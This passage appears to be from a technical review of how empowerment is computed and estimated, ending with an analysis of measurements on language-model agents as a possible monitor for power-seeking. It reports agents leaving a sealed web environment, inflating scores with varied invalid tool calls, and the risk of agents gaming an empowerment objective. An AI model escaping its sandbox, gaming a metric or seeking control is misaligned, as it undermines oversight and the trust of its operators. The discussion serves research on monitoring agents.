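With five actions per step, an agent has 5ⁿ sequences of n steps. The table below gives the size of the channel on open ground (own calculation).

| Steps | Action sequences | Cells within reach | Entries in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 190,625 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 221 | 2.2 billion |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 841 | 80 quadrillion |

At eight bytes per entry, the ten-step channel needs about 17 gigabytes, which a good workstation can hold. The twenty-step channel would need about 640 million gigabytes. Either calculation gives the empowerment of a single state, so mapping a maze requires one for every cell.

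Each row of the table also has to be calculated. Jung and colleagues show how, using a world with three states and two actions. In state 1, action A leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.9. After two A's, the agent is still in state 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because no other route leads back there. Repeating this calculation for every sequence and every outcome fills the table. This requires the probabilities for each single step, so computing empowerment exactly requires a model of how the world responds. Estimators based on sampling or neural networks can do without this model, but their results are approximate.

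Some of the growth can be avoided without changing the result. In a deterministic world, a search that moves outwards from the start and remembers where it has been will find the 221 reachable cells without listing all 9.8 million sequences. Sequences with identical outcome distributions can also share one row. If moves on open ground fail at random, with the same probability everywhere, the order of the moves makes no difference. Ten steps then give 1,001 different rows and twenty steps give 10,626 (own calculation). This shortcut doesn't work near walls, because moving north and then east may succeed where moving east and then north is blocked.

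Pinto and Ribeiro's work gives an idea of the practical limit for a channel without such shortcuts. They study a channel that randomly deletes bits of a message without showing the receiver which are missing. They recalculate the entries of the full table from a much smaller one instead of storing them, and spread the work over thousands of parallel threads on a graphics card. With 2²⁹ inputs, about 537 million, the hardest cases took up to 1,100 rounds of about 400 seconds each, or five days on one card. They also reached 2³¹ inputs, but only for shorter outputs, and in the hardest of those cases they had to accept an error of up to 0.05 bits instead of 0.005.

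In the five-action world, 2²⁹ inputs correspond to a horizon between 12 and 13 steps, and 2³¹ inputs to a horizon between 13 and 14 (own calculation). A machine five times as fast would extend the horizon by roughly one step.

### Keeping only some of the sequences

If an agent can't consider every sequence, it might consider only the most useful ones. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed this in 2011 under the name "impoverished empowerment". As Salge and colleagues describe it, the agent lists all sequences of a manageable length, keeps a limited number that contribute most to empowerment, and extends each of these from the point where it ends. It repeats the selection and extension until the sequences are long enough.

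An agent that works in blocks of five steps and keeps ten sequences after each block evaluates 3,125 sequences in the first block and 31,250 in each later one. For a horizon of twenty steps, it evaluates 96,875 sequences in total instead of 95 trillion (own calculation).

The pruned value is only a lower bound on empowerment, because removing action sequences never increases capacity. With ten sequences left, it can't exceed log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, whereas the full empowerment for twenty steps on open ground is 9.72 bits (own calculation). The pruned value may still rank states sensibly, since an agent in a dead end will struggle to find even ten sequences that lead to different places. Measuring the gap would require scoring the discarded sequences, which pruning was meant to avoid.

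Pruning can also discard an end point whose value appears only later. Suppose that one of the 61 cells within five steps contains a boat that leaves immediately afterwards. At the first selection, this cell is just one end point among 61. If the agent keeps ten of them at random, it loses the boat 84% of the time, along with access to everything across the water (own calculation). Salge and colleagues report that a little noise improves the selection. Noise makes the outcomes of neighbouring end points overlap, so the method prefers sequences that lead to different regions, whereas without noise two neighbouring end points are as good as two distant ones.

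In *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2011 paper, Anthony (2017) puts working within limits like those of a living organism ahead of both processing speed and results. The thesis also assumes that the agent has an explicit model of its world, so the agent must still know the dynamics even though pruning means it doesn't have to list every sequence. A later method in the thesis groups sequences by how similar the futures they lead to are, which lets an agent keep several different strategies instead of many versions of one. Anthony tried it on a box-pushing puzzle, a chase game modelled on Pac-Man and a gambling problem. The thesis leaves approximations that behave similarly but need less computation for future research.

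### When the agent can react

Everything above concerns open-loop empowerment, in which the agent fixes its actions in advance. Closed-loop control seems to take much more computation, because a plan must include an action for everything the agent might observe. If there are two possible observations after each step, a three-step plan specifies 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 actions. With five possible actions, that gives 78,125 plans instead of 125 sequences, and for ten steps the number of plans has more than 700 digits (own calculation).

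The version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use is far cheaper than this suggests. It counts the whole path, and the agent sees the full state at every step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the directed information adds up one step at a time. It is then possible to work backwards from the end (own derivation). Let V_t(s) be the empowerment that remains in state s when t steps are left, with V₀ = 0. Then

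V_t(s) = max over p(a) of [ I(A; S′ | s) + Σ p(s′ | s) V_{t−1}(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and p(s′ | s) is its probability under the chosen p(a). Blahut–Arimoto solves each of these small problems after one change: an action's score also includes the average value of V in the states it leads to. For two steps on open ground, this gives the same 4.64 bits as counting the paths did.

For a maze of 100 cells and a horizon of ten steps, this shortcut requires solving 1,000 small problems with five actions each, and it gives the value for every cell at once. A single open-loop calculation over the same horizon involves 9.8 million action sequences. The shortcut works only because the measure includes the whole path. If it includes only the final state, as in the original definition, the information no longer splits into separate steps, and the agent's choice among complete plans becomes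 one very large channel again.

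## How is empowerment estimated when the environment is too large to enumerate?

A walking robot senses dozens of continuous quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, so researchers can't write out a table with one row per action sequence and one column per outcome. They instead use random samples from a model, a formula that holds for simple dynamics, or a neural network trained on the agent's experience. Each of these methods introduces errors. If an estimate can only be too low, the agent has at least that much control and may have much more.

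### Sampling outcomes from a model

Jung and colleagues keep a finite list of action sequences but let the outcomes vary continuously. They need a model that gives a distribution, usually normal, of resulting states for each sequence. Blahut–Arimoto runs as before, except that a sequence's score is an integral over all possible outcomes. They estimate this integral by averaging over random outcomes drawn from the model.

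Suppose an agent can push a cart one metre left or right, and random noise, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre, also shifts the cart. The distributions of the cart's final position after the two pushes overlap, and empowerment is 0.49 bits. If the standard deviation is only ten centimetres, the distributions barely overlap and empowerment is almost exactly 1 bit (own calculation).

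The algorithm evaluates each sampled outcome under every sequence, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of sequences. With 3,125 sequences and 100 samples for each, one round takes nearly a billion evaluations (own calculation). Jung and colleagues used horizons of three or five steps.

Assuming that the agent uses all actions equally often saves work but can greatly underestimate empowerment. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, this assumption gives about 0.08 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit.

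If there is no model, the agent can learn one. Jung and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth functions to observed transitions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. To look several steps ahead, they feed the average prediction for one step into the next and ignore the uncertainty. They expect this to understate the spread of outcomes, but only negligibly over such short horizons. Understating the spread makes actions look more reliable, which should raise the estimate. Sampling error also raises it, because the search for the best distribution gives more weight to sequences whose random samples happened to look distinctive. A coarse list of actions lowers it, so the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

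### A formula for linear dynamics

If the outcome is the agent's push plus normally distributed noise, sampling is unnecessary. Suppose the push may be of any size, with a limit on its average square. Among all distributions with a given average square, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so the best way to choose pushes is also normal. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the outcome gives

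C = ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise),

where signal and noise are the average squares of the two contributions. For the cart, a signal equal to the noise gives 0.5 bits, close to the 0.49 bits from two fixed pushes.

With several independent directions of control, capacity is the sum of one such term for each direction. The agent has a limited total effort to divide among them. Suppose each unit of effort produces a signal/noise ratio of 1 when the agent pushes forwards but only ¼ when it pushes sideways (own calculation):

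- With 2 units, the agent should put everything into pushing forwards, which gives 0.79 bits. An even split would give 0.66.
- With 10 units, it should put 6.5 into pushing forwards and 3.5 into pushing sideways, which gives 1.91 bits.

The weaker direction gets nothing until the total effort exceeds 3 units. Engineers call this water-filling because the stronger direction of control receives effort first, just as the deepest part of a basin fills first.

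By the same formula, reducing the noise variance to a hundredth of its original value raises the cart's empowerment from 0.5 to 3.33 bits. With no noise, the capacity is infinite, because an agent with infinitely fine control could encode any amount of information in the cart's exact position. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little noise to deterministic simulations, which they interpret as the limited precision of motors or sensors. The resulting estimate depends partly on how much noise they add.

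Real dynamics are rarely linear, so the formula usually gives an approximation around the current state. It may overestimate empowerment near a wall by counting positions on the far side, or underestimate it by missing a switch that responds only to a hard push. LatentGCE (Zhao et al., 2021) trains a network to represent the state so that the dynamics are approximately linear, then applies the formula. When Ji and colleagues tested it for *Scaling Empowered Agents*, it found the region of high empowerment for a pendulum and for a ball in a box, but it did worse with a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which hardly moved. They attribute such difficulties to the method's need for training data that cover the action sequences available in high-empowerment regions.

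### Predicting the actions from the outcome

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) removed the need for a model of the dynamics. Its method uses a neural network, q, that takes a start state s and an end state s′ and assigns a probability to each action sequence a that could have led from one to the other. If the network can reliably recover the actions, different action sequences must lead to distinguishable end states.

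To turn this into a bound, write mutual information as the drop in uncertainty about the actions:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s) = H(A | s) + E[log p(a | s, s′)].

E stands for the average over what happens when the agent acts, and p(a | s, s′) is the true probability that the actions were a. This probability is usually unknown, so q takes its place. The substitution changes the average by exactly a KL divergence:

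E[log p(a | s, s′)] = E[log q(a | s, s′)] + E[D(p ‖ q)].

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only lower the total:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s, s′)].

In the noisy world of left and right, the outcome matches the action with a true probability of 90%. If q also gives 90%, the bound is exact, at 0.53 bits. If q gives 70%, the bound is 0.36 bits. If q gives 99.9%, the bound is only 0.002 bits (own calculation), so an overconfident network can make the estimate miss almost all of an agent's control.

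The bound depends on the world's transition probabilities only through an average, which can be estimated from experience. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts q to give high probability to the actions the agent took, and the second makes the agent more likely to choose sequences that q predicts well. If q were exact and there were no further constraint, these steps would be the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Mohamed and Rezende also train a network to output a state's empowerment directly. Because the network is fitted to the bound, its output can be slightly above or below the bound.

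One test compared a neural network's estimates with exact values in rooms of at most 400 states. The network's only input was images of 20 by 20 pixels, and the horizon was five steps. In a world with two rooms, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00, with an R² of 0.90. If R² here measures agreement with the exact values, the method ranked the cells almost perfectly but shifted or stretched the scale. An agent can choose where to go from the ranking alone, but comparing empowerment with a threshold in bits requires accurate values.

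The computation per training step grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. This allowed experiments in scenes with far too many states for the exact method, including a continuous simulation in which the agent learned to escape a pursuing predator. There were no exact values for these scenes to check the estimates against. Scaling the method further has proved difficult. Ji and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description because no code was available, and their version failed even on the pendulum and the ball in a box.

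A network could also predict the outcome instead of recovering the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this is usually harder, because a state can have many possible successors, while few actions could explain a given transition. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless uses two outcome predictors, only one of which receives the action as input. The reward is the difference between their prediction losses. In one grid world, it cut the average training needed for success from 6.7 million to about 670,000 steps, although a novelty reward needed only 330,000. The reward is inspired by empowerment but is not a bound on it, because the connection between the two depends on three assumptions about the networks.

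### Skills instead of action sequences

Recovering a long action sequence is difficult even when the agent has good control, because many sequences lead to the same place. Skill-learning methods replace the sequence with a skill z, one of the reactive policies described earlier. A classifier q then estimates which skill the agent was using from the start state and a later state. The agent's reward is

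log q(z | s, s′) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. The reward is high if the later state gives the skill away, so different skills learn to lead to different places.

With eight equally likely skills and a classifier that always gives the correct one a probability of 80%, the average reward is log₂(0.8 × 8) = 2.68 bits out of a possible 3 (own calculation). The average reward is a lower bound on effective empowerment, and therefore on potential empowerment. It can fall short of potential empowerment because the classifier is poor, because the agent has learned poor skills, or because there are too few skills, since the average reward with K skills cannot exceed log₂ K bits.

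According to Ji and colleagues in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, skill-learning methods generally assume a fixed starting state, and they maximise only effective empowerment. They therefore don't teach the agent to look for a better starting state.

### Contrastive estimates and their ceiling

A classifier over continuous skills has to produce a probability density, which is awkward to learn. Contrastive estimation replaces this with a multiple-choice test. The most common version, InfoNCE, shows a network a start state, a later state and B candidate skills, only one of which the agent really used. The network gives each candidate a score f, and training raises the score of the true candidate relative to the others. The estimate for one such test is

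log₂ [ e^f(true) / ((1/B) Σ e^f(j)) ],

where the sum runs over all B candidates. Its average is a lower bound on the mutual information. The true candidate is itself part of the sum, so the ratio can't exceed B and the estimate can't exceed log₂ B, however much control the agent has.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues compare 1,024 skills when they calculate the normalised reward, which limits the reward to 10 bits. An agent that can set 20 switches independently has 20 bits of empowerment, and a contrastive estimate would need at least 1,048,576 candidates to reach that value. For 40 switches, it would need about 1.1 trillion (own calculation). An estimate near the 10-bit limit therefore can't distinguish an agent with 10 bits of empowerment from one with 40.

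Some contrastive methods don't fix the zero point of their estimates. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to raise a person's effective empowerment, using an estimator that may be off by an unknown constant. This is harmless for training, because adding the same constant everywhere doesn't change which action is best, but it means the estimate can't be used as an absolute number of bits.

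Another family of estimators uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which has no ceiling of this kind:

I ≥ E_true[f] − ln E_mismatched[e^f].

The first average is over true pairs of action and outcome, and the second is over shuffled pairs. Very rare pairs can dominate the second average, and a finite sample will probably miss them. A network that gives a huge score to every true pair in the sample and zero to every shuffled one produces a huge estimate, even if the agent has little control. The inequality holds for the exact averages, but an estimate from a sample can be far too high.

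### What a finite sample can guarantee

Neither problem would matter if a better estimator could avoid both. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no estimator can do so without assumptions about the data. Their theorem covers any method that takes N independent pairs of observations and returns a number which, for every possible distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% that number is at most

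2 ln N + 5 nats,

regardless of the true value. In bits, this is 2 log₂ N + 7.2. A thousand samples can thus guarantee about 27 bits at most, a million samples 47 bits and a billion samples 67 bits (own calculation).

The proof is related to the birthday paradox, in which a group of only 23 people is likely to include two who share a birthday. Suppose a million samples are all different. The number of possible values may be infinite or only a few trillion, because repeats become likely only when the number of samples is near the square root of the number of values. With N samples, a cautious method therefore has to allow for the entropy being as low as about log₂ N² bits. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the method can't guarantee more mutual information than that.

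*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a tighter limit of ln n nats for lower bounds that compare n true pairs with n mismatched ones. With a million of each, the limit is about 20 bits. The empowerment of an agent that moves around a small grid is well below these limits. But if we count whole paths, an agent with five distinguishable options at each of 100 steps has 232 bits of empowerment, and guaranteeing that much from samples alone would take about 10³⁴ samples (own calculation).

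The limit applies only to methods that work for every distribution. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) shows how to calculate a range that contains the true mutual information with a chosen probability, provided we know how many actions and outcomes are possible. The calculation first bounds the total difference between observed and true frequencies. Keeping this bound to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 4,000 samples for five actions and five outcomes, 26 million for all five-step sequences on open ground, and about 300 billion for all ten-step sequences (own calculation). The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of entries in the table, so this approach has the same problem as exact computation.

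McAllester and Stratos also propose giving up the guarantee and estimating two entropies separately, then subtracting one from the other. Each estimate tends to be too high, so the difference can err either way. In their synthetic experiments, this method did better than the existing variational lower bounds. Their theorem therefore allows an accurate estimate of a large empowerment, but not a guaranteed one without further knowledge.

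### Learning without a simulator

A researcher with a simulator can return to the same state and try many actions, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. The method Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) present in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* needs only a model that predicts a compact code for what comes next, which is easier to learn than a full simulator. They report that their agents learned skill sets of similar size to those of the leading method, which has access to a model of the dynamics, even with high-dimensional observations and very noisy dynamics. Their objective is a substitute for the mutual information between skills and states, so its value is not simply an estimate of empowerment in bits.

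*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) uses only another agent's recorded behaviour. Each record contains a state, an action and the next state, with no label for what the agent was trying to do. The method has to estimate where 50 new skills would lead without running them.

One way to estimate empowerment from recorded data is to predict which states each skill will visit. These are the current state plus the states the skill will visit from the next state, with later visits counting less. A network can therefore learn to make these predictions from single recorded transitions, even if the recorded agent never followed the skill for two steps in a row. A second network adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart, while a penalty keeps their actions close to the recorded ones. The mutual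 information between skill and predicted future approximates potential empowerment. With 50 skills, the estimate cannot exceed 5.64 bits, and prediction errors can make it too high or too low.

Garg and colleagues say that true empowerment is impossible to compute in their environments, so they check whether their estimates vary sensibly between states. In a maze, the estimate for the ant is highest at corridor junctions and falls in dead ends and at teleporters that send the agent to a random place. For a robot arm, the estimate rises as the gripper takes hold of a block and falls while the arm carries it, because opening the gripper would lose the block. These patterns are plausible, but they can't confirm that the estimated number of bits is correct.

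None of the four older estimators adapted to the same kind of data gave a comparable map. One equaled its upper limit of log K almost everywhere, and another, based on the Donsker–Varadhan bound, was virtually unbounded. The new estimate was also used as a bonus for agents that later had to reach goals in the same environments. It improved learning over the basic agent in five of the nine combinations of task and dataset and made little difference in the others.

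### Seeking potential empowerment at scale

In October 2026, Ji and colleagues wrote in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that they knew of no prior work that maximises potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous environments. That is still a fair description of earlier work, but *Scaling Empowered Agents*, from the same group that month, proposes a method for doing this, called SEE.

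SEE trains the two policies described earlier, one that travels and one that carries out skills. In each episode, the travelling policy runs for 100 steps. The agent then draws a skill and follows it from there, for 300 steps in the continuous environments. A contrastive classifier learns to recognise the skills. The travelling policy's reward is the average predicted reward of eight randomly drawn skills.

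Ji and colleagues tested SEE with the ant in an arena, the ant with a football, and a gripper with three blocks. The travelling policy took the ant to the middle of the arena when empowerment was measured over the whole state, and to the ball when it was measured over only the ball's position. It also took the gripper to the blocks and kept it there. LatentGCE and the 2015 variational method did neither reliably. When LatentGCE did get the ant to the ball, the ant sometimes kicked it into a corner, where it would be harder to control.

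In Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to Minecraft with 1,345 numbers in each observation, the agent reached 7 to 8 of 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the previous best agent without an external reward. It collected materials, made tools and fought off enemies. The game is discrete, and the version of SEE used there needs a simulator because it copies the game's state to try new skills from the same point.

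These results come from environments far more complex than the pendulum and small grids, but they are weaker evidence about the accuracy of the estimates. The reward is in theory a lower bound on potential empowerment, but the continuous version reuses old experience in a way that Ji and colleagues acknowledge introduces bias. They also warn that an estimate can be high when the skills barely change anything, so they judge the agents by distances and achievements instead of bits. In Craftax-Classic, the two measures favoured different versions of the method. The version with the most achievements, more than nine, used a reward without the correction that makes it a bound on empowerment.

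## What has been measured on language-model agents?

A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation, such as the contents of a web page, and writes its next action, such as a click on a link. *EELMA* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced a method for estimating the empowerment of such agents from recordings of their behavior. The full paper, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

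The work began in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The project page describes it as groundwork for monitoring power-seeking, the tendency of an agent to gain control over its surroundings. The published paper focuses more on evaluation. Benchmarks require people to write tasks, whereas empowerment can be estimated without knowing the agent's goal.

### From text to bits

EELMA estimates effective empowerment, with the agent's next action as the input and a later state as the outcome. An agent that always responds to a page with the same action scores 0 on that page.

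The recordings therefore have to contain varied behaviour, and much of the variety comes from giving the agent different goals. Suppose an agent that reliably goes where it is sent is standing at a fork. It is equally capable whatever its goals are, but it scores 1 bit if half of them lie to the left, 0.47 bits if nine in ten do, and 0 bits if all of them do (own calculation).

Text makes counting difficult because the same situation can be described in many ways. EELMA starts with an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A further layer, trained on the recordings, compresses each list to 32 numbers. Small networks then give every pair of a current and a later state two scores. One score, f, also takes the action into account, and the other, g, does not. Training is contrastive, as described earlier: from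 a batch of 256 records, each score has to pick out the later state that really followed. If training succeeds, the scores for a current state s, an action a and a later state s′ are approximately

f = log [P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′)] + c₁

g = log [P(s′ | s) / P(s′)] + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are unknown constants. Subtracting g from f removes P(s′), the overall frequency of the later state. What remains is

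f − g = log [P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)] + c₁ − c₂.

Apart from the leftover constant, this measures how much more likely the action made the later state. Averaging it over the recordings gives the estimate of effective empowerment.

Suppose a page has two links and the agent clicks them equally often. Each link opens its own article nine times in ten and the other article otherwise. One of the articles makes up 5% of all later states in the recordings. When its own link leads to it, f is log₂(0.9 / 0.05) = 4.17 bits and g is log₂(0.5 / 0.05) = 3.32 bits, a difference of 0.85. When the other link leads to it, the difference is −2.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.53 bits, the same as in the noisy world of left and right (own calculation).

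A single record can thus have a negative value, but the true average can't, because mutual information is never negative. The estimated average is sometimes negative because the networks learn from limited data and the two constants may not cancel completely. The estimate can be too high or too low, although Song and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. It is the difference between two imperfect scores, so if g falls further short of its true value than f does, the result is too high.

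### Two puzzles with known answers

Song and colleagues first tested the method on two games in which effective empowerment can also be computed by counting. In Gridworld, the agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid containing four boxes that it can move. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Starting positions and goals were random. According to an appendix, the method's estimates differed from the values computed by counting by between 0.7% and 28%.

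Counting is a good measure only if the same states recur often. If a state occurs only twice, with a different action and a different later state each time, counting gives an estimate of 1 bit even if the actions had no effect (own calculation).

In a second test, a small language model rewrote each state in varied English. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in bits) relative to values computed directly from the original states.

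| Method | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, fixed format | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| EELMA, reworded states | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Counting, reworded states | 0.302 | 0.438 |

Counting probably fails because it treats each new sentence as a new state. Most states then have only one recorded action, which leaves almost no choice to measure. In Gridworld, the average from counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011 bits after the rewording. EELMA's average hardly changed, which is good evidence that it can identify the same situation in different words. Still, an error of 0.048 bits is more than a third of the average being measured.

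The Tower of Hanoi result is doubtful. An appendix gives a true average of 0.295 bits and an EELMA average of only 0.025 after the rewording, and Song and colleagues acknowledge there that the estimate degrades substantially. If the typical error and the averages weight the states alike, the error can't be smaller than the 0.27-bit gap between the averages. The error of 0.127 must therefore come from a different weighting or a different run (own calculation).

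The choice of embedding model also affects the error. In Gridworld with reworded states, the smallest of three models had an error of 0.034 bits, compared with 0.045 and 0.054 for the other two. Leaving the embedding model unadapted roughly doubled the error, and fully retraining it caused training to collapse.

Song and colleagues also gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment and statistics about each state, and asked it to score each state's empowerment. Its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. This is limited evidence of how well the model can estimate empowerment, because the prompt asked for scores from 0 to 10 and gave 3.25 and 4.80 as good examples, while the true values were a few tenths of a bit.

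Removing the instruction to reason in writing before each move lowered an agent's effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a 4-by-4 Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three steps raised effective empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families showed no such pattern. Across these variations, agents with higher scores also tended to earn more reward. None of the changes gave the agent new moves, so its potential empowerment stayed the same, while its effective empowerment tracked how well it used its options.

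### Browsing the web

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out realistic tasks on working copies of websites that are isolated from the internet. Song and colleagues used four of its sites: GitLab (where programmers share code), a copy of the forum Reddit, a shop, and the shop's administration pages. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The benchmark has too few tasks to train the estimator, so they had a language model write additional goals, which did not count towards the agents' rewards.

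Discounted reward gives less credit for a success the more steps it takes. Its reported correlation with empowerment is 0.83 to 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages, but the relation is flat in the shop.

These correlations are based on very few data points. The averages published for the three OpenAI models are enough to reproduce the reported range, and to calculate the correlations using the plain success rate instead. Both columns are the reference's own calculations.

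| Site | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shop administration | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shop | −0.11 | −0.99 |

With only three points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.83 or more almost one time in five (own calculation). The correlation of −0.99 for the shop also means little, because it too rests on three models, which succeeded in 29, 24 and 28 of 187 runs. On Reddit, o3 had the lowest empowerment of the three models, although it succeeded most often, in 17% of runs against 14% for GPT-4o. It took about 20 steps per success, compared with 14 for GPT-4o, so its discounted reward was also lower. At best, then, the empowerment score followed a mixture of success and speed.

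Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward is only 0.39, which is weak support for using empowerment to compare agents across environments. One reason is that the same empowerment can correspond to different rewards on different sites. GPT-4o's empowerment was 0.71 bits on Reddit and 0.46 bits on the administration pages, but it earned more reward on the administration pages. Simple measures of variety, such as how many different pages an agent visits, did worse, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.16.

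Song and colleagues suggest that agents in the shop were limited by their reasoning. Finding the price range of a printer, for example, requires reaching the right pages and then comparing the numbers on them. The agents could already navigate well, so more control over which page they saw didn't help.

### Logging in

In the experiment closest to the original aim of monitoring power-seeking, Song and colleagues turned off WebArena's automatic login for the shop's administration pages. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them, and it received no separate reward for doing so.

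GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Without memory it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. EELMA's average empowerment estimate was 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, since the agent entered only 22 invalid usernames.

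The ICML summary of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* describes the method as automatically highlighting moments of unexpected access, without anyone specifying what to look for. The experiment supports part of this claim, since the estimator separated successful attempts from failed ones without any information about what a password was or that logging in mattered. A monitor based on a list of forbidden actions would have needed an entry for logging in.

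But the researchers had already picked out the login attempts before comparing their scores. A monitor would have to find them among all the clicks and scrolls, and the reported results don't include how often ordinary actions score as high. One reason to expect many false alarms is that GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits on the normal administration pages, where it was already logged in, more than the average for a valid login. This comparison is rough because the two versions of the site differ.

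An individual action's score also doesn't measure how much access the action gives. If the networks were exact, an action's average score would be the KL divergence between its outcomes and the average outcomes from the same state (own derivation). The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives an action the same score. The divergence can't be negative, so the −0.094 reflects estimation error or chance. It is high for any action with unusual consequences, useful or not. Suppose an agent enters the right password nine times in ten, and the results of right and wrong passwords can always be told apart. An exact calculation would give 0.15 bits for the right password and 3.32 for the wrong one, and an agent that never got it wrong would score 0 for logging in (own calculation). Comparing the empowerment of the states before and after the login would be a more natural way to detect a gain in access.

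The access wasn't improper either. Song and colleagues call the page with the passwords hidden, but the WebArena instructions printed in their appendix give the agent the page's address. The agent also had to log in to do its task, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it was seeking access or following instructions.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Qwen2.5 did poorly on the Reddit tasks, yet its empowerment was about the same as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the sealed copy of Reddit and visited outside addresses, mostly the real Reddit and its help pages. The researchers call this "jailbreaking", although they attribute it largely to confusion between the copy and the real site. The outside pages raised its empowerment by making its later states more varied.

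The score was a misleading measure of skill at the task but arguably a correct measure of control, since the model did choose among more pages. A safety monitor should detect when a model leaves a sealed environment. The score did reflect the additional reach, but the total was unremarkable, similar to those of two models that left far less often. The researchers found the cause by looking at the addresses the model had visited.

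The other failure occurred on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents act as customer-service staff and use software tools to look up and change records. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the airline tasks, empowerment and reward both rose with model size, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3–7% of the time, empowerment fell as model size rose. Smaller models made up varied invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages, and EELMA counted the link between call and message as control.

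An error message can carry a lot of information about the action that caused it. If an agent picks at random among eight tools that don't exist, and each error message repeats the name of the tool, the agent has 3 bits of effective empowerment (own calculation), even though no customer record has changed. This result follows from the definition and isn't an estimation error, because the agent does control the text it will read next. Ji and colleagues warn about agents that change controllable but meaningless variables, so they sometimes calculate empowerment over only part of the state.

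Across both sets of τ-bench tasks, the empowerment estimate has a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward, but this is based on only six data points. Measures of variety did worse, with a correlation of −0.71 for the spread of states visited, because they scored erratic behaviour even higher. So subtracting g from f removes some of the effect of variety, but it can't remove the effect of variety that the agent itself causes.

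### Power-seeking

In Appendix M of the paper, which discusses power-seeking directly, Song and colleagues write that high empowerment doesn't necessarily make an agent power-seeking. They propose using the score as a preliminary screen for influential actions and to quantify a tendency to seek power, but the only evidence they refer to is the login experiment. To measure that tendency, they would need to give agents a choice between similar ways to do a task, some of which bring more control, and see which the agents choose. They haven't done this.

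In the same appendix, the researchers also recommend empowerment as a training objective for language-model agents. Training on the score would encourage the behaviour that the screen is supposed to detect, and would reward agents for exploiting errors in the score. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers acknowledge that optimising for empowerment can lead agents to game the metric or explore unsafely. They also note that the measure misses indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, which would matter for an agent whose main output is text.

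For WebArena, training the estimator added about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs, and the estimates stabilised with roughly half of the data. Given these modest requirements, it is surprising that nobody appears to have repeated the measurements on other language-model agents by October 2026. The closest work to a replication is by Garg and colleagues, who adapted the subtraction of two contrastive scores to simulated robots. They found the resulting map reasonable but noisy, and it showed only the coarser trends.

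Other recent work measures something else. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* concerns the empowerment of a person who writes with an AI assistant. It uses the fact that the information an action carries about the future can't exceed the entropy of the action itself:

I(A; S′ | s) ≤ H(A | s).

The assistant then writes the predictable, low-entropy text and leaves the less predictable choices to the person. The same inequality would give an upper bound on an agent's effective empowerment through its next action, which could be used to check EELMA's estimates. The worked example in *Active Inference* is a two-step maze without a language model.

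GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5 are much less capable than the models of late 2026. The three OpenAI models succeeded in only 5–17% of their WebArena runs, depending on the site. It is unknown whether the empowerment score would still track performance among agents that succeed most of the time.

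## How far does the number depend on the description of the state?

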